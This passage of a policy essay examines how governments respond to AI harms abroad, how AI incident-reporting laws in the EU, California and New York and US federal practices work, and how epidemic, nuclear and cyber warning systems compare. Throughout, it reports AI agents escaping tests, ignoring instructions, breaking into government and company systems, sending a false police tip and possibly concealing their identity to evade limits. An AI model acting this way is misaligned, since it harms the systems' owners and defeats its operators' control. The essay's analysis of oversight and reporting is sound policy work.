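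That defence justifies the regulator's conduct better than it justifies the handling of the inbox. PM&C's own review says that incidents of this kind "were warnings months ago", which amounts to admitting that the government had relevant evidence before September. Officials only needed to think the same thing could happen in Australia, not be confident that it would, to ask the developers a question.

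### How other governments took the Australian news

Once Australia had announced the breach, every other government knew that an AI agent given a harmless task could end up inside a public system. The news should have been nearly as useful to Britain as it was to Australia, except for the details of the flaw in the Australian portal.

British politicians treated AI incidents abroad as relevant to Britain. On 13 October the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, warned that the country's cyber defences were likely to be breached (Collins, 2026, *UK cyber defenses 'likely' to be breached, warns AI minister*). In November the House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026) noted that AI agents had escaped from tests and accessed government systems. It listed ten gaps in Britain's arrangements, including the absence of any mandatory incident reporting.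 The committee explicitly took incidents that had mostly happened elsewhere as evidence about Britain, which is the opposite of differencing (dismissing an incident because it happened somewhere different). But the committee can only make recommendations. Britain's AI Security Institute, which tests the most capable models, still depends on companies' voluntary cooperation, and eight weeks after the Australian announcement Britain had no general law on the safety of these models.

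The European Union was in a different position because it already had a law and an office to apply it. According to Fischer and Presta (2026), in *AI Goes Off Script*, OpenAI reported the Hugging Face breach to the EU's AI Office, which judged the report insufficient and opened an investigation. They add that it is unclear whether the law required OpenAI to report at all. Even so, the AI Office could receive the report and ask for more, much as Frances Kelsey could keep asking about thalidomide. The investigation was public by mid-October.

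On 21 September more than 20 countries, including Singapore and Australia, backed a call by the leaders of Finland and Norway for control of frontier AI. Albanese's office had known about the Medicare portal breach for two days, and Pearlman reports that the government used it to strengthen its case for joining. It is hard to see the other signatories' support as a reaction to the breach, since they would not read about it until three days later.

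### The American sequence

The United States is a poor case for studying how governments neglect foreign AI harms, because OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Hugging Face are all based there. The July breach involved American companies on both sides, and no federal law clearly required anyone to report it.

On 29 September the White House released an accord with OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta, Google, xAI and Nvidia. Fischer and Presta describe it as a commitment to four layers of controls and to audits. The accord came five days after Albanese's announcement. That is very little time to negotiate with six companies, so the summer's breaches in the United States are a likelier cause than the Medicare incident. A few days after the accord, President Trump unveiled a task force called the Super Intelligence Force.

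Then Anthropic disclosed incidents of its own. In May and August, a model that was supposed to fill in a practice copy of a government form had instead submitted 20 incomplete visa applications to a live State Department website. The department processed none of them and said its systems were never compromised. In July, another model had sent a false tip to the Philadelphia police. Anthropic detected it only in late September and told the police in early October. The police complained about the delay.

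*The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026) describes the reaction. The task force said that developers must immediately disclose incidents involving their models. Within days it put Emil Michael, a senior defence official, in charge of designing the disclosure process. The day after that, three federal agencies published voluntary practices for handling what they call control incidents, in which an agent takes significant uninstructed actions that get around the limits its operator has set. The practices also cover near misses, and they apply whether or not anyone outside the company is harmed.

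These two incidents are about as close as the AI cases come to a matched pair. Two weeks earlier, an allied prime minister had publicly complained in New York that an American company took "way too long" to tell him what its agent had done. The accord that followed was about controls and audits, at least as Fischer and Presta describe it. The demand for immediate disclosure came when the websites were American, even though the visa forms incident was, if anything, milder, since the model had entered nothing that was closed to the public.

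Three things weaken the comparison. The task force was less than a week old when it made its demand and might have made it anyway. Anthropic's disclosure also showed that slow detection was not unique to OpenAI. And the two events were so close together that ordinary delay could explain the difference. The comparison suggests discounting, but it rests on one pair of cases, in the country with the most reason to pay attention to its own developers.

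"Must" also overstated the requirement, because Michael still had to design the process and the agencies' practices were voluntary. Even though the harm had happened at home, the government started with the easiest steps.

### Grok and the harm that arrived everywhere

Grok is a chatbot made by xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, and available on his social network, X. In December 2025 it began to produce thousands of sexualised images an hour of real people without their consent. Some showed children. Just Security's *Grok Showed the World What Ungoverned AI Looks Like* describes how each government responded. Malaysia and Indonesia banned the chatbot. Britain's communications regulator opened an investigation, and French authorities widened an existing one and raided X's offices in Paris. India demanded compliance reports, Brazil's chief prosecutor set a five-day deadline, and the European Commission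 ordered X to preserve documents. California's attorney general told xAI to stop.

Major governments acted within days, which is evidence against a general claim that they are slow to take AI harms seriously. But none of them was reacting to a harm abroad. Anyone with an account could make the images, and the victims could live anywhere, so the harm reached most of these countries at about the same time. Governments could respond quickly because they didn't have to judge whether a foreign event applied to them, and many already had laws against such images.

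xAI stopped Grok from making the images in places where they were illegal, so only countries prepared with a suitable law got even partial protection, however alarmed ministers elsewhere were. Just Security blames the lack of any means of coordination rather than a lack of political will, and the speed of the national responses supports this. Its statement that nobody effectively stopped the images is slightly too strong, since xAI did change Grok country by country under pressure.

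### Automated welfare errors

Governments had an earlier chance to learn from one another's mistakes with automated decisions. From 2013 to 2015, Michigan used a computer system to accuse tens of thousands of unemployed people of fraud, often with no human check. The state later reviewed about 22,000 of the automatic findings and reversed 93% of them. One fault was that the system could spread a person's earnings evenly over a quarter, so someone who had worked for only part of it seemed to have hidden income in the remaining weeks.

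Australia's Robodebt scheme made much the same error. It took people's annual income from tax records, averaged it over fortnights, and asked for money back when the average did not match what they had reported. Between 2015 and 2019 the government raised unlawful debts against more than 400,000 people. In the Netherlands, tax officials wrongly accused tens of thousands of parents of cheating on childcare benefits. They relied partly on a risk-scoring model, introduced in 2013, that counted foreign nationality as a sign of risk. The Dutch government resigned over the affair in January 2021.

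These governments could not have learned much from one another before starting their own systems, but they could have learned while the systems were running. The Michigan and Dutch systems date from the same year, and Michigan's errors became widely known only in 2015 and 2016, after Australia had begun. Reports of the Michigan review were public by early 2017, yet Australia kept averaging incomes for almost three more years.

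It is unclear whether anyone in Canberra knew about Michigan, and knowing may have made no difference. Government lawyers had advised in 2014 that the plan would need a change in the law, and people complained loudly once they received the letters. Officials who persisted despite both would hardly have stopped because of events in an American state. Like the NHS before WannaCry, they were neglecting evidence from their own country.

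The Michigan and Australian systems mostly applied fixed rules and had little in common with modern AI models. Each government had also built or bought its own system, so the similar faults were separate mistakes. The Medicare incident, by contrast, resulted from faults in one company's model and controls.

### What is different about AI

| | How it reached the next country | Usable lead time | Who knew first |
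|---|---|---|---|
| COVID-19 | Infected travellers | Four to eight weeks in Europe and the United States | Doctors and officials in Wuhan |
| Crisis of 2007–08 | Losses, frozen lending and frightened investors | Five weeks for Northern Rock; over a year for Germany's bank law | Banks and markets |
| WannaCry | The same unpatched software | A few hours | The victims |
| Grok | The same chatbot, used everywhere | Almost none | Users and victims |
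| Medicare agent | Directly, from a developer's own systems | None | The developer, 54 days later |

A harm from a widely used AI system is unusually good evidence about risk elsewhere. A British official who read about Wuhan had to judge whether the virus would reach Britain and whether British hospitals were like Chinese ones. There is much less of this uncertainty with an agent that can open any website. The Medicare agent reached Australia because OpenAI had given it a question about medical spending, and a different question might have sent it to Canada. The first country to be hit is largely a matter of chance, so *k* in Bayes' rule is high for nearly every country.

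Local defences still matter. On the same morning, the same agent tried to breach two Australian institutions and succeeded at only one. The other may have had better security or just different software, but a government that heard of the breach in time could at least have checked its other sites for similar flaws.

If one company's model causes the harm, that company can correct it for the whole world at once, which would push *k* below 1. A government might therefore reasonably leave the repair to OpenAI, which says it is spending more than $500,000 a day on reviewing its agents' past behaviour. But this argument is weaker because several developers have had the problem. Google's Gemini broke into three companies during an outside laboratory's test, and Google told the public almost two months later, when a newspaper asked. Anthropic's models had also broken into other organisations' systems.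 xAI showed with Grok that a company able to correct a fault everywhere may do so only where the law requires it.

AI incidents differ from ransomware and epidemics mainly in who discovers them. People harmed by ransomware or an epidemic can see the harm and raise the alarm, but Services Australia did not notice the incident involving it. By early October OpenAI had told more than 100 organisations around the world about incidents involving its agents, and its review was still going on. A foreign ministry or health department has no independent way to learn what is in such a review, and most governments have no authority over the company that holds it. The Commons committee points out that American and Chinese firms develop most of the leading models and are beyond the reach of British law.

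AI therefore fits the first step of the argument better than the earlier risks did, but fits the second much worse. In February 2020 ministers had the news from Wuhan and did little with it. In the summer of 2026 the Australian government had the news from Hugging Face, but the most important facts about its own exposure were in California. Nobody there looked for them for two months, and nobody passed them on for another month. There is less evidence on the third step. The American demand for disclosure and the unmonitored inbox in Canberra look like discounting, while the British committee and the rush to act on Grok do not. None of these governments had long enough to show what it would have done with a clear warning.

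## Whom AI incident reporting laws protect and inform

OpenAI knew about the Medicare breach for about a month before it told Australia. The argument's fifth step is that better reporting would bring earlier preparation, and its simplest form is a law forcing companies like OpenAI to report sooner. Such a law helps only if its definition covers the event, the company has noticed it, and the report reaches a government that can use it.

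### What companies have to report

The EU's AI Act contains two separate reporting duties. Article 55 applies to companies whose general-purpose models pose "systemic risk", which the law presumes of any model whose training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. They must report serious incidents to the European Commission's AI Office "without undue delay", along with possible corrective measures. Under Article 3(49), an incident is serious if it directly or indirectly leads to one of the following:

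- a death or serious harm to someone's health
- a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
- a breach of EU laws that protect fundamental rights
- serious harm to property or the environment

A near miss does not meet this definition. Companies that have signed the EU's Code of Practice, a voluntary guide to complying with the Act, accept some further duties. According to a summary by the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on AI risks, they must report an incident within 2 to 15 days depending on severity, send updates every four weeks, and file a final report within 60 days of resolving it. They must also look for incidents in news reports and research papers, and give users and outsiders a way to report them.

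Hennis (2026), in *OpenAI Filed A Serious Incident Report It May Not Have Owed*, points out that the Code mentions near misses three times, though the Act never does. Under the Code, for example, a company must reassess its whole safety framework if near misses suggest that the risks are no longer acceptable. This provision requires the company to learn from near misses but not to tell anyone about them.

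The Act's other duty, in Article 73, starts later and covers high-risk AI systems, such as those that help run power grids. The provider must report a serious incident to the authorities of the member state where it occurred, normally within 15 days, and those authorities must immediately notify the Commission. Only incidents inside the EU trigger these reports. *EU Regulations Are Not Ready for Multi-Agent AI Incidents* (Fernández Ashman, Anwar and Bieńkiewicz, 2026) also criticised the Commission's draft guidelines for assuming that a single system causes each incident. In Germany's fuel market, pricing algorithms reacted to one another and prices rose without anyone coordinating them, so it is unclear which company would have had anything to report.

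California's SB 53 covers developers of models that took more than 10²⁶ operations to train. They must report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must tell a suitable authority within 24 hours. The thresholds of 50 casualties or $1 billion in damage apply to only one kind of incident, harm from a "catastrophic risk". Two other kinds require a death or bodily injury, one after a loss of control and the other after someone steals or tampers with the model itself. The fourth kind requires no injury and covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls, in a way that shows a materially greater catastrophic risk, outside a test designed to provoke the deception.

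New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 take effect in January 2027 and shorten the deadline to 72 hours. But Fischer and Presta note that both laws use essentially the same definition as California, and that no breakout by an AI agent has yet clearly met that definition.

*Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response*, which the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the National Security Agency (NSA) and CISA published in October 2026, sets out ten voluntary practices. It defines a control incident by what the agent did rather than how much harm followed. An agent that makes an unauthorised payment could cause a control incident even if the payment is small. If an attacker tricked the agent into paying, the event does not count, because somebody instructed the agent to pay. Hoefer reports that companies can share information about near misses with all three agencies.

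The agencies "strongly encourage" companies to adopt the practices (NSA, 2026). The White House's AI task force went further and called disclosure a national security obligation, but its statement specified no penalties or means of enforcement (Aydogan, 2026, *Trump administration mandates AI incident reporting after Anthropic disclosure*). The broadest American definition is therefore in a nonbinding document.

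| Rule | What must have happened | Who receives the report | Deadline | Near misses | Passing it on |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU, Article 55 and Code | Death, serious harm or a breach of rights law | AI Office | 2 to 15 days under the Code | Companies study them | May tell foreign regulators under a confidentiality agreement |
| EU, Article 73 | The same, from a high-risk system in the EU | Authorities where it occurred | Normally 15 days | Not covered | Must tell the Commission |
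| California, SB 53 | Death, injury, catastrophic harm or certain deception | Office of Emergency Services | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are at risk | Only certain deception | May tell the federal government and state bodies |
| New York and Illinois, from January 2027 | Essentially as in California | State authorities | 72 hours | Essentially as in California | No duty to tell other countries |
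| US federal practices | An agent gets around its operator's limits | Affected parties and federal agencies | Voluntary | Covered | No duty to tell other countries |

None of these rules requires anyone to warn a government outside the jurisdiction that made them. Article 78 of the AI Act lets the Commission exchange confidential information with foreign regulators, but only under a confidentiality agreement. SB 53 lets California pass reports to its governor, legislature and agencies and to the federal government, but does not mention foreign governments.

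Harm abroad can still qualify as a reportable incident. SB 53 does not require the victims to be in California, and Article 3(49) of the EU AI Act does not say where a death must occur. So a disaster that an American model caused in Kenya could be reported to authorities in California and the EU, while Kenya's neighbours received no report.

### Was the Hugging Face breach reportable?

California officials said the breach of Hugging Face fell below the state's reporting threshold, according to *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes* (2026), a policy brief by Zaheed Kara of the AI governance think tank GovAI. OpenAI did notify the EU, but lawyers disagree about whether it had to.

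Fischer and Presta consider it unclear whether OpenAI's breach had to be reported, because it killed nobody, stopped no critical infrastructure and violated no obvious fundamental right. They add that the Commission has said serious incidents include cybersecurity breaches, but its guidance is not binding. Bastians and Herbosch (2026), however, conclude in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We're Lucky* that the breach was reportable, although future incidents may not be.

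"Serious harm to property" is probably the category most open to dispute. A company that has to rebuild its servers after an intrusion has lost something, but the Act does not set an amount at which the loss becomes serious. Lawyers who agree on the facts of the breach could therefore still disagree about whether the company has to report it.

They could also disagree about whether the Act applied. It exempts research, testing and development before a model goes on the market, but not testing in real-world conditions. OpenAI was running an internal test when its agents escaped. The exemption could cover both the test and its consequences, or it could end once an agent reaches somebody else's computers. The second reading seems closer to the exemption's purpose, since an outside company is no better off if the agent attacking it is unfinished. But legislators evidently did not have escapes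 in mind when they wrote the exemption, and Constantin (2026), in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*, reported that lawyers disputed the Act's reach.

As of early December, the EU had not yet opened a formal investigation of OpenAI, although Fischer and Presta and Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) both described it as investigating the company. Stanciuc's *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (2026) quoted a Commission spokesperson as saying that the Commission had "only sent requests for information" and was assessing the replies. Formal proceedings could open in December or January, and the Commission can fine a company up to 3% of its yearly sales.

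OpenAI's other reporting decisions have not closely matched how serious the events were. The Brussels Times' *EU launches investigation into new incident of OpenAI's takeover* (2026) reported that in May thousands of the company's agents allegedly ignored instructions and took control of a German website. The site was a dormant wiki, and Hennis finds it hard to fit the incident into any category in Article 3(49), yet OpenAI filed a serious incident report. Euractiv's *EXCLUSIF : OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité* (2026) reported that the company filed none for an incident involving RubyGems, a public library of software code. The AI Office knew about that incident and was in contact with OpenAI.

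A company has some reason to report when in doubt. Signatories of the Code agree that a report "is not an admission of wrongdoing", and a company already criticized for secrecy may find it easier to file than to argue. But a government can't base its plans on reports that companies file only when they think it wise.

The requests the EU sent under its law in October covered security, outside evaluation and how the companies monitor the use of their models, according to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026). Stanciuc adds that the Commission also asked whether the breaches had affected any organisations in the EU. Australia could usefully have asked the same question in July. The Commission took about three months to ask it, though its powers to enforce the rules on these models began only on 2 August. This modestly supports the fifth step, because a reporting law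 gave an authority a reason to look for harm at home and the power to demand answers, although it didn't make the authority act quickly.

### How many days a deadline would have saved

OpenAI had recorded the Medicare breach by 12 August. Suppose a law had required the company to tell Australia about it within a fixed time of that date, and the government had then taken the same 14 days to announce it.

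| Deadline | Latest date for the report | Days saved | Days from breach to announcement |
|---|---|---|---|
| None, as happened | 10 September | 0 | 97 |
| 15 days | 27 August | 14 | 83 |
| 72 hours | 15 August | 26 | 71 |
| Same day | 12 August | 29 | 68 |

A 72-hour reporting deadline would have removed about 27% of the delay, and a 15-day deadline about 14%. Even reporting immediately on discovery would have removed only 30%, because a deadline that starts when a company discovers an incident can't shorten the time before discovery, which here was up to 54 days.

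These savings are also the most one could expect, because a company can spend several days deciding whether an event meets the legal definition and may argue that it had not discovered a reportable incident until it had decided.

A duty to look for incidents could have saved more time than a duty to report them. If OpenAI had reviewed its agents' activity within 14 days of each run and recognised the breach, it would have found it by 3 July, 40 days earlier than it did. With a 72-hour reporting deadline as well, Australia would then have received the report by 6 July, 66 days before the actual email. But someone checking a routine piece of research in June might have missed the breach, since OpenAI found it in August while looking for intrusions after the Hugging Face breach.

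Similarly, most of the delay over the false tip to the Philadelphia police came before Anthropic detected the tip and before any reporting deadline could have started.

A reporting deadline that starts when a company discovers an incident may discourage it from looking for incidents. A developer that reviews its logs every week will find more incidents, and have to file more reports, than one that reviews them once a year. Legislators could reduce this incentive by requiring regular reviews, or by penalising companies that miss incidents a competent review would have found. The federal practices include monitoring for unexpected activity and checking that the monitors work, but developers can ignore these practices.

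### Would anyone have told Australia?

California's SB 53 was already in force when the agent entered the Medicare portal, but the breach caused no known injury and nothing close to $1 billion in damage, so OpenAI probably did not have to report it to the state. If the same thing happened in 2027, the New York and Illinois laws would not require a report either.

Under the European Commission's guidance on cybersecurity breaches, Article 55 might have covered the Medicare incident. If so, OpenAI would have reported it to the AI Office in Brussels. The office would have had no duty to tell Australia, and could have done so only under a confidentiality agreement. European officials could therefore have learned about a break-in at an Australian government website before any Australian did.

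The federal practices come closest to helping, because one of the ten is to coordinate with affected parties. A company that followed it would have contacted Services Australia directly. But the agencies published the practices in October, four months after the breach, and even under them OpenAI could have chosen how and when to make contact.

Notifying the victim of an incident also does not warn other governments that could still prepare. Suppose a Canadian health department ran the same software as the Medicare portal. It would not be an affected party, because no agent had entered its website. Yet it would have had the most to gain from an early warning, because it could have repaired the flaw before anything happened, whereas by September Services Australia needed to repair a flaw that an agent had already used.

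Canada would learn of an incident only if someone made it public. The federal practices encourage companies to disclose incidents publicly, but the wider White House plan for overseeing advanced models had no process for this in September, at least for unreleased models, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026). GovAI notes that the public learned of the recent incidents from independent researchers, government testers, the companies whose systems the agents had entered, and the developers themselves, and it does not list mandatory reports to regulators among these sources.

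One defence of the existing laws is that legislators did not mean them to warn the world about flaws in websites. California's legislators wanted reports of catastrophes, and an emergency office could do little with news of a minor intrusion in Canberra. Other countries can also pass their own laws. Australia plans to legislate in 2027, and the EU shows that a government can impose duties on foreign developers that sell to its citizens. This may be harder for a country with a small market, because a developer could more easily withdraw its product than comply.

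### Proposals for wider reporting

GovAI's brief recommends that governments require reports of near misses and of incidents during training, testing and internal use. It says they should also have outsiders investigate the worst cases, specify what data companies must keep, and try out legal protection for companies that report early and candidly. The brief also recommends making agents easier to trace to their developers. It says developers should have to plan how they will fix failures, and someone should check that they do and share the lessons across the industry.

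Once OpenAI knew about the breach, a reporting law's coverage of internal use would have mattered most to Australia, because the agent belonged to an internal research project. Making agents traceable could have helped earlier. If the agent had identified itself as OpenAI's when it visited the portal, Services Australia might have noticed something odd in its own records and asked the company. But an agent that is evading its limits may not identify itself honestly, and staff would still have had to read those records.

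Lessons shared across the industry would reach other developers, but none of the brief's seven recommendations would by itself send a report to a foreign government. This omission is reasonable because the brief is about preventing the next failure at its source. If a developer learns from an incident and corrects its agents everywhere, other countries benefit even if nobody informs them. They need their own warning when the flaw is in their websites or when the developer is slow to correct its agents.

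Wei and Heim (2026), in *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*, studied nine reporting systems in industries where safety is critical, mainly to advise the United States. They identify seven choices that a designer has to make:

- the goal of the system
- who sends and who receives reports
- which types of incident it covers
- whether harm must already have occurred
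- whether reporting is compulsory
- whether reporters can stay anonymous
- what happens after a report arrives

The purpose of a reporting law affects most of the other choices in its design, so a law written for one purpose may serve another badly. Wei and Heim list several uses for reports, including preventing repeats, discovering new risks, testing whether safeguards work and helping insurers set prices. An insurer can wait a year for complete data, while a government that wants to check its websites before the next AI agent arrives needs a short message within days, even if half the details are missing.

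Regulators run some incident reporting systems, and agencies that do not regulate run others. American aviation uses both. Pilots can report near misses to NASA, which cannot punish them, instead of to the Federal Aviation Administration, which can. For AI, a regulator might take compulsory reports of serious harm, while a technical body takes voluntary reports of near misses. In the United States, NIST could plausibly be that technical body, since it sets standards rather than enforcing laws.

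### Fear of lawsuits and the need for secrecy

A good incident report explains what failed, when the company found out and what its engineers knew. Hoefer observes that this information would be just as useful to someone suing or prosecuting the company. If lawyers respond by removing every admission from the reports, other developers and governments will learn little from them.

*Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development*, a paper from the think tank Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, proposed protecting companies from liability that arises from taking part in a reporting scheme. It also suggested that developers pay a sum in advance and get it back gradually as they participate in good faith. It is hard to decide how far the liability protection should go. If reporting an incident cancelled all liability for it, a careless company could avoid paying its victims by reporting what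 it had done. A narrower rule would stop courts from using the report itself as evidence but let victims sue using any other evidence they could find.

Companies may have less to fear from the law than this objection suggests. Fischer and Presta point out that America's main anti-hacking statute requires proof that someone intentionally accessed a computer without authorisation, which is hard to show when an AI agent acted on its own. Companies still face civil claims, fines and bad publicity. A company whose customers trust it with their data probably worries about bad publicity at least as much as about a lawsuit.

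Secrecy can also protect the public, because criminals could use a report of how an agent entered a portal to do the same until someone repairs the flaw. SB 53 exempts incident reports from California's public records law, and the state will publish only an annual summary that combines incidents and removes names. This protects unrepaired systems in California, but it also keeps the reports from foreign officials responsible for similar systems. Governments could avoid most of this conflict by sharing reports confidentially. Where that isn't possible, a company could at least name the type of flaw immediately and publish the details after the repair.

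### Too many reports, too few readers

The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, objects to deadlines that leave no time for thorough analysis. Its slides for a NIST workshop, *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026), also warn against rules under which companies accidentally trigger a duty to report by sharing information with one another.

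The objection to short deadlines is fair if the law requires a complete report at once, but it is much weaker against the EU Code, under which companies submit a first report and then updates. After the Medicare breach, OpenAI accepted that it is better to share partial information early. Services Australia could start repairing its website without knowing why the agent had misbehaved.

Overlapping duties are a more practical problem, and they are already a burden in American cyber reporting. AMPYX CYBER's *CIRCIA Harmonization* (2026), by a consultancy that works with utilities, notes that US agencies' deadlines and definitions also differ. An AI developer may face the same problem internationally. If the organisations that OpenAI told about its agents were in 30 countries, each with its own form, its staff could spend the first week filling in forms instead of finding out what else the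 agents had done. A common form would help if governments agreed on what counts as a reportable incident. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026) doubts that agreement will be easy, since the United States still had no settled definition of a reportable cyber incident four years after Congress passed its reporting law.

Near misses would add many more reports. Suppose an office receives 1,000 reports a year, each takes three hours to assess, and one in 200 contains a warning that matters. The office would need about two full-time staff to do the 3,000 hours of work. At $60 an hour, it would spend $180,000 to find five useful warnings, or $36,000 each. Preventing one serious breach could easily be worth more than that.

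With half a person instead of two, the office can properly assess only about a quarter of the reports, and it will probably miss most of the five unless it can tell which reports are urgent. So the risk of too many reports is mainly a reason to pay for readers and sort reports by severity, rather than to exclude near misses. The Frontier Model Forum similarly warns governments not to treat a reporting mandate as a substitute for the ability to respond. Even a small volume of messages can be delayed when staff check only once a day, as happened with Services Australia's security inbox.

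### Harms without a frontier developer

All of these laws and most of the proposals assume that a large company runs the model and can examine its records. Matias and Zhang (2026) argue in *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models*, a response to New York's new rules, that this assumption leaves out a growing part of the danger. In June 2026, researchers at the University of Toronto demonstrated a computer worm that used publicly available AI models running on local machines and changed its strategy as it spread. A criminal who released such a worm would not report it, and the company that published the model would have no record of what the worm was doing.

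Matias and Zhang call for independent incident reporting to cover such cases. California already lets members of the public report critical safety incidents, but Fernández Ashman and colleagues found no clear route for users, researchers or whistleblowers in the EU's draft guidelines on Article 73. For a worm, older cyber reporting laws may work better than either set of AI rules. Victims would know something was wrong with their computers, as Telefónica did on the morning of WannaCry, even if they did not know an AI model was choosing the next target.

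## How governments warn one another, and what is proposed for AI

A developer that reports an AI incident to the EU or California may have met its legal duty even if no other government at risk hears about it. Governments agreed long ago to warn one another directly about epidemics and nuclear accidents. They have looser arrangements for financial crises and cyber attacks.

### Disease outbreaks

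The International Health Regulations, which bind nearly every country, took their present form in 2005, after SARS. They put the duty to report on the government of the country where an outbreak happens. Once national officials hear of an urgent event, they have 48 hours to assess it. They must tell the World Health Organization (WHO) about even a single case of smallpox, SARS, wild polio or a new type of human influenza. For anything else they answer four questions:

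- Is the effect on public health serious?
- Is the event unusual or unexpected?
- Is there a significant risk that it will spread to other countries?
- Is there a significant risk that other countries will restrict travel or trade?

If the answer to any two is yes, the government must notify the WHO within 24 hours of the assessment. A national government can therefore lawfully take three days to report an outbreak after hearing of it, in addition to the time a local clinic took to notice it. AI reporting deadlines that start at discovery have the same weakness, because they don't limit how long discovery takes.

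The WHO can then pass the information to other governments in confidence. If the event looks serious enough, the director-general consults a committee of outside experts and may declare an international emergency. The declaration comes with recommendations, for instance on screening travellers, but governments are free to ignore them. Governments have a permanent duty to maintain basic surveillance and response services, and the declaration adds no specific requirements to that duty.

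In January 2020 the World Health Organization issued the highest alert it had, and most Western governments did little for weeks. Since 19 September 2025 its director-general has also been able to declare a "pandemic emergency". This applies to an infectious disease that requires rapid international action because it is spreading widely within several countries, exceeding what their health systems can handle, and causing substantial social or economic disruption. A high risk of these things is enough, so the director-general can declare the emergency before hospitals fill. The United States rejected the amendments that created the new level. In other countries the higher alert may get more ministers' attention, though it probably would not have changed much in Britain in February 2020, when ministers already had their worst-case figures.

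### Nuclear accidents

On 28 April 1986, radiation alarms sounded at Forsmark, a Swedish nuclear plant. The radiation came from Chernobyl, more than 1,000 kilometres away, where a reactor had exploded two days earlier. The Soviet Union did not announce the accident until the evening of the 28th. By the end of September, governments had negotiated the Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident and begun to sign it.

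Under the convention, a government must immediately notify the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) and any country that an accident may physically affect, giving the time, place and nature of the accident. It must then supply what it knows about the cause, the radioactive release, the weather and any radiation measurements, and keep this information up to date. The IAEA passes the notice on to its members. A country that receives a notice can ask for more information and is entitled to a prompt answer, but the convention does not require it to protect its own population by, for example, handing out iodine tablets or keeping cattle indoors.

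The duty to notify applies when radioactive material has crossed or may cross a border and could affect safety in another country. The convention sets no numerical threshold for this, so the government of the country where the accident happened judges whether it applies. In autumn 2017, monitoring stations across Europe detected ruthenium-106, a radioactive metal, but their readings could not establish what had happened. A French institute placed the source between the Volga and the Urals. Russia denied any accident, and no country sent a notification. The amounts in Europe were too small to harm anyone's health, so it is arguable whether the duty applied.

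The convention is designed for harm that spreads, so its notices help a neighbour prepare for a radioactive cloud but are not meant to help a distant country that runs the same type of reactor. Countries share lessons about faulty equipment through a separate reporting system, which the IAEA runs with the OECD's Nuclear Energy Agency. AI incidents may need both kinds of message, because an agent that is still active is a danger to others now, and the flaw it used may also exist in websites it has never visited.

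### Financial crises and cyber attacks

In November 2008 the leaders of the G20 asked the IMF and what is now the Financial Stability Board, a body of central banks, finance ministries and regulators, to carry out early-warning exercises together. The exercises take place twice a year, whether or not an incident has occurred. Staff look for unlikely but plausible events that would do great damage, work out how the damage would spread, and suggest policies to limit it. The IMF concentrates on economies and the financial links between them, and the Board on weaknesses in regulation. They present the results to finance ministers and central bank governors in private.

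Countries have to supply the IMF with economic data, but nobody has to report a particular loss for the exercise, and ministers do not have to respond. Because the meeting is private, staff can call a country's banks fragile without starting a run, but outsiders cannot check whether the warnings were good or whether anyone acted on them. This is a drawback because IMF staff were too optimistic before 2008 even in confidential sessions.

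Cyber security has the most informal system. Two years after the Morris worm disabled thousands of computers in 1988, several response teams founded a forum called FIRST, which now has hundreds of members around the world. Most countries have a national team that collects warnings and passes them on. Members report to one another voluntarily and label each message to show how widely it may be shared. Recipients may not share a message marked red, but anyone may publish one marked clear. A good warning names the affected program, the version and the fix, so the recipient hardly has to judge whether it applies at home.

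The European Union has made part of this compulsory. Under its NIS2 directive, if a significant incident concerns two or more member states, the authority that received the company's report must inform the other affected states without undue delay. The national team must also give the company initial feedback and any advice it requests, within 24 hours if possible. Few other systems give companies anything in return for reporting.

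Voluntary exchange depends on trust, and FIRST suspended its Russian and Belarusian members in March 2022, after Russia invaded Ukraine. The suspension was understandable, but computers there run much of the same software as those elsewhere, so other countries may now take longer to learn of flaws that attackers first use in Russia or Belarus.

| System | Who must report | What sets off a warning | What other governments must then do |
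|---|---|---|---|
| Health regulations | The country where the outbreak is | Four named diseases, or two yeses out of four | Consider the WHO's advice |
| Nuclear convention | The government responsible for the plant or activity | A release that could matter in another country | Nothing specific |
| IMF and Financial Stability Board exercise | Nobody, for a particular incident | Nothing; it takes place twice a year | Nothing specific |
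| Cyber response teams | Nobody, outside regional rules such as NIS2 | The sender's judgement; in the EU, a significant incident concerning two or more states | Nothing specific |

### What a warning costs the government that gives it

South Africa reported a new variant of the COVID-19 virus to the WHO on 24 November 2021 and announced it publicly the next day. That evening Britain said it would suspend flights from South Africa and five of its neighbours. Other countries followed, and the United States barred most foreigners who had recently been in any of eight southern African countries. South Africa's foreign ministry called the bans "akin to punishing South Africa for its advanced genomic sequencing".

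The variant, which the WHO named Omicron, had already left Africa. Dutch laboratories later found it in samples taken as early as 19 November. On 15 December, Britain took the African countries off its list because Omicron was already spreading in Britain. A ban might still have made sense for a government that wanted a few more days to give booster vaccines. But South Africa lost its visitors just before the summer holidays, and the countries that imposed the bans had learned of the danger from South African scientists.

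It is easy to see why another government might keep quiet. Let T be what it loses when other countries learn of an outbreak and restrict travel and trade, and A the value of the help it gets if it reports. Let q be the chance that others will find out anyway, and D the further damage to its reputation if they do. Reporting costs T − A, and silence costs q × (T + D) on average. A government that considers only its own interests therefore reports if

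T − A < q × (T + D)

If T is $200 million, A is $50 million and D is $100 million, such a government reports only when q is above 50%. The formula leaves out the money the warning saves other countries, which might be $1 billion.

Governments have tried to change each of these terms. To raise q, the health regulations let the WHO use news stories and other unofficial sources and ask the government concerned for confirmation. The government must at least acknowledge the request within 24 hours. WHO staff learned of the Wuhan pneumonia cases this way, from a notice on the city health commission's website. They asked China about the cases on 1 January 2020 and received information on 3 January. Radiation monitors raise q for nuclear accidents.

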